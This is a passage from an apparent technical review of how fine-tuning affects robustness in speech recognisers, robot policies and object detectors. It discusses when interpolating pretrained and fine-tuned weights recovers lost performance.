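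The table gives word error rates in per cent, where lower is better. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Test audio | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech (media channels on YouTube) | 12.17 | 9.02 | −3.15 |
| Private set of noisy recordings | 11.87 | 12.82 | +0.95 |
| FLEURS-TR (read sentences), clean | 6.55 | 9.18 | +2.63 |
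| FLEURS-TR, all 20 sound conditions | 10.92 | 13.49 | +2.57 |

This is an outright loss on the same task, like CLIP's on ImageNet-R. MediaSpeech is only loosely in-distribution, because the training audio resembled it but came from other sources. The FLEURS-TR result is the better evidence of a loss, because another team built that test from 100 public recordings, with added noise and audio compression, and anyone can repeat it. The 95% interval for the increase over all 20 conditions is 1.1 to 4.2 points. The loss occurred even though the training data included 8.3 hours of FLEURS speech and the developer had used other FLEURS recordings to decide when to stop training.

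More varied training data was associated with a smaller drop in performance. A later model, trained on a broader mixture, was 1.3 points worse than the pretrained one across the 20 conditions. Another, trained further on mostly synthetic news speech, was 4.4 points worse. The models also differed in other settings, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole difference.

The developer's own checks didn't reveal the problem. On 120 clips from an in-house collection of broadcasts that also supplied training data, the model trained on the broader mixture had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for the pretrained model. A later experiment used a test of 4,181 clips, but these also came from a source used in training. Adding clips from the same source makes the estimate of in-distribution error more precise but doesn't test robustness.

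#### Why averaging didn't help

An early attempt at weight interpolation averaged two fine-tuned models and, unlike WiSE-FT, left out the pretrained weights. One was the leaderboard model, and the other was that model trained further with added noise and echo. The averaged model had an error rate of 8.7% on clean FLEURS-TR speech, between the two models' 8.0% and 9.2%, which seemed to contradict the image results.

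Model soups also leave out the pretrained weights, but they combine separate fine-tuning runs. Here the second model inherited whatever damage fine-tuning had done to the first, so it is unsurprising that averaging them didn't undo it.

A second experiment did interpolate towards the pretrained weights, using the full-size Whisper large-v3 and 875 hours of more varied audio. The steady rise in errors mentioned earlier came from this experiment, but it was measured on speech from one of the training sources, where the fine-tuned model had the advantage. On the full FLEURS-TR test, fine-tuning raised the error rate only from 8.26% to 8.34%, so there was almost no loss for interpolation to repair. The interpolated model at α = 0.7 had an error rate of 8.32%.

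Neither experiment shows whether WiSE-FT would have helped the original leaderboard model. The developer's final model averaged three checkpoints from the second training run and reached 8.16% on FLEURS-TR, too close to the pretrained model's 8.26% to count as an improvement. Unlike the leaderboard model, it combined a larger model, new data and checkpoint averaging, so we cannot attribute avoiding the loss to any one of these changes.

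#### A Kazakh test with two kinds of recogniser

The same study repeated the experiment in Kazakh. LoRA training on 12.5 hours of read speech lowered Whisper large-v3's error rate from 33.2% to 31.9% on held-out recordings from FLEURS, one of the two training sources. On a separate collection of Kazakh speech, the rate rose from 57.4% to 58.6%, even though Whisper already got most words wrong there.

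A further experiment compared Whisper with MMS, a recogniser from Meta. Whisper has a decoder that generates the transcript piece by piece, using its earlier output. MMS, which has no such decoder, assigns a character or a blank to each short stretch of audio, and a fixed rule turns these into text. Both models were trained on the same 12.5 hours of volunteers' recordings, with LoRA weights equal to 2.0% of Whisper's parameters and 1.6% of MMS's. The table gives the change in word error rate, in percentage points, on other kinds of speech from the same collection.

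| Test speech | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.2 | −3.5 |

Fine-tuning made Whisper worse overall and MMS better in each of three separate runs. The effect on Whisper varied with the style of speech. It improved on prepared parliamentary speeches, which most closely matched its training recordings, and worsened most on spontaneous conversation. MMS improved on all five styles of speech.

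One possible reason is that Whisper's decoder learned the wording and style of the training sentences and then favored them on all speech. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in their pretraining data, their size and how much room they had to improve. Freezing Whisper's decoder in one run and its encoder in another would be a more direct test. The comparison does show that the same narrow training data can cause a loss on the same test speech in one model but not in another.

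### Robot control

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies that had already learned many tasks. They then tested the policies on the new task in the original scene, on the same task in altered scenes to measure robustness, and on other tasks to measure forgetting.

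In the real-world experiments, a robot arm learned to wipe a whiteboard from 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a rack from 100. All the demonstrations for a task took place in one setting, and the shifted tests changed the objects, background or camera angle. Existing fine-tuning methods scored about 70–80% in the original setting but 30–50% on average in the altered ones.

Yadav and colleagues then averaged the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, as WiSE-FT does, and called the method RETAIN. In the altered scenes, it scored above 60% on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task, about the same as in the original whiteboard scene. They chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one altered scene and tested it on two others, so the method needed some access to shifted conditions.

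These scores are imprecise because each evaluation had only ten trials. If each trial could only succeed or fail, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would score between 40% and 80% in nine evaluations out of ten. The actual scoring gave partial credit, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The consistency across the two tasks is better evidence than either score alone.

A gap in success rate between the original and altered scenes doesn't show that fine-tuning did damage. In simulated versions of three other tasks, models with weights close to the pretrained ones almost never succeeded in altered scenes, because they didn't know the new task. Fine-tuning raised success there, but less than in the original scene. CLIP, by contrast, could already classify most renditions and sketches before fine-tuning. The robot result is closer to the one on iWildCam, where averaging also helped although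 the pretrained model did poorly.

#### Keeping old tasks and handling new scenes

The simulations did show forgetting. The longer a policy trained on a new task, the worse it became at tasks from pretraining. With weight averaging, the policies did about as well on those tasks as before fine-tuning.

Two other results show that preventing forgetting isn't enough to make a policy robust. Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning almost always helped with old tasks but didn't always help with the new task in altered scenes. Andreassen and colleagues found much the same with replay in image classifiers. In one simulated task, a lower learning rate preserved more of the policy's ability on old tasks but gave lower success in altered scenes, possibly because the policy hadn't learned the new task well enough.

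Yadav and colleagues compared policies pretrained on 20,000 robot recordings, on about 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. On the plate task, averaging raised success in altered scenes more as the pretraining data grew, while its effect in the original scene stayed about the same. This suggests that the gain comes from what the policy learned about varied scenes during pretraining, and not just from smoothing out errors in the fine-tuned weights.

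The policies contain an image encoder, a language model and a part that produces movements. In simulation, averaging only the language model's weights and leaving the other parts fully fine-tuned worked about as well as averaging everything. Yadav and colleagues don't claim to know why, but the result is a reason not to assume that loss of robustness under visual changes must come from the image encoder.

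### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them. *Losing the name before the box* studied how fine-tuning a detector for a narrow purpose affects its detection of objects outside the new set of classes. The main experiments used two datasets, one of tabletop objects and one of car parts and damage, each with 22 classes, 185 training images and 62 validation images.

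The researchers then tested the detectors on 21,861 objects in COCO, a general image collection used in pretraining. None of these objects belonged to the fine-tuning classes, so the test measures forgetting rather than performance on the target task. Forgetting still matters for a detector that has to notice an unexpected obstacle.

The main measure ignores names. For each object b, let r range over the detector's top 300 candidate boxes. Coverage is the share of objects for which

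maxᵣ IoU(r, b) ≥ t,

where IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and t is a threshold. At t = 0.5 a box can fit fairly loosely, while t = 0.7 requires a closer match. The table gives coverage in per cent and falls in percentage points.

| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Before, t = 0.5 | After, t = 0.5 | Fall, t = 0.5 | Fall, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 95.1 | 85.1 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
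| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 95.1 | 78.7 | 16.4 | 30.1 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 98.0 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 52.2 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 98.5 | 97.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| RF-DETR | Cars | 98.5 | 92.6 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 92.1 | 82.3 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| YOLOX | Cars | 92.1 | 74.1 | 18.0 | 23.8 |

Coverage fell in every case while accuracy on the new classes rose. For example, OWLv2's in-distribution mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds and correctly names objects, rose from 63.8 to 79.8. The loss of coverage couldn't be determined from in-distribution accuracy, since two YOLOX models with the same mAP of 18.2 on the car images had coverage of 61.1% and 72.5% at the stricter threshold.

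Fine-tuning reduced OWLv2's ability to name objects much more than its ability to locate them. OWLv2 recognises classes from text, so the researchers could still test it on classes left out of fine-tuning. Its average precision on those objects fell from 55.6 to 7.2, although its boxes still covered 78% of them at the looser threshold. This resembles the large zero-shot losses in fine-tuned CLIP models, where a newly fitted head could recover much of the accuracy. Nobody fitted new heads to the fine-tuned OWLv2 models, so how much class information they kept is unknown.

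YOLOX also lost less than its coverage suggests, because it still drew boxes around most of the objects but ranked them too low. When the researchers counted all 8,400 candidate boxes instead of the top 300, the drops in coverage at the looser threshold shrank from 10.5 and 17.8 points to 0.8 and 2.4 in the three runs scored both ways. At the stricter threshold, much of the loss remained because the boxes had moved.

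Learning to treat unlabelled objects as background accounted for only a small part of the damage that fine-tuning did to YOLOX and Faster R-CNN. When the researchers left likely objects out of the part of the loss that penalises boxes on the background, the detectors recovered only 5–16% of the fall at the looser threshold.

On a separate test set, fine-tuning lowered three detectors' coverage of 61 classes they had learned in pretraining by 2.8 to 9.3 points, but raised their coverage of 691 classes they had never learned by 2.5 to 4.5 points. Fine-tuning had therefore not made the detectors worse at finding objects in general.

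#### Stored normalisation statistics

Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, with a share of 0.25 for the pretrained model (α = 0.75 in the notation used here), recovered part of the lost coverage without further training. Coverage rose in all six combinations of detector and dataset tested, and mAP on the new classes fell by at most 2.5 points. At the looser threshold, the reported figures imply that YOLOX recovered about 10 of the 18 points lost after training on cars and about 6 of the 10 lost after training on tabletop objects.

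Part of this recovery came from numbers that gradient descent doesn't train. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which transforms each feature x into

γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Training adjusts γ and β by gradient descent. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are running statistics that the network stores as it processes training images. Averaging only the trained weights leaves μ and σ at their fine-tuned values.

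In YOLOX, also averaging these statistics accounted for about a third of the recovery after training on cars and over half after training on tabletop objects. It also raised mAP on the new classes by nearly a point compared with averaging the trained weights alone. Vision transformers such as CLIP's usually normalise each input separately and don't store such statistics, so they avoid this issue.

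Recomputing the statistics on images from the new domain, a common alternative, left mAP about the same but gave 2.2 to 3.5 points less coverage than averaging the stored values. Fully restoring the pretrained statistics recovered most of the coverage but lowered mAP by 14.5 points. These results favour pretrained statistics partly because the coverage test uses COCO, the source of YOLOX's pretraining images. The best choice might be different for the new classes under a distribution shift.

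With larger shares of the pretrained weights, the detectors quickly became much less accurate on their new task. For YOLOX on tabletop objects, mAP was 80.0 at α = 0.75, 66.6 at α = 0.5 and 24.2 at α = 0.25. CLIP, by contrast, kept all its gains on ImageNet at α = 0.5. This is probably because CLIP has a usable head both before and after fine-tuning, whereas YOLOX's pretrained head doesn't cover the new classes. YOLOX's fine-tuned class layer therefore has to stay unchanged during interpolation, and it receives features it wasn't trained on as the other weights move back towards their pretrained values.
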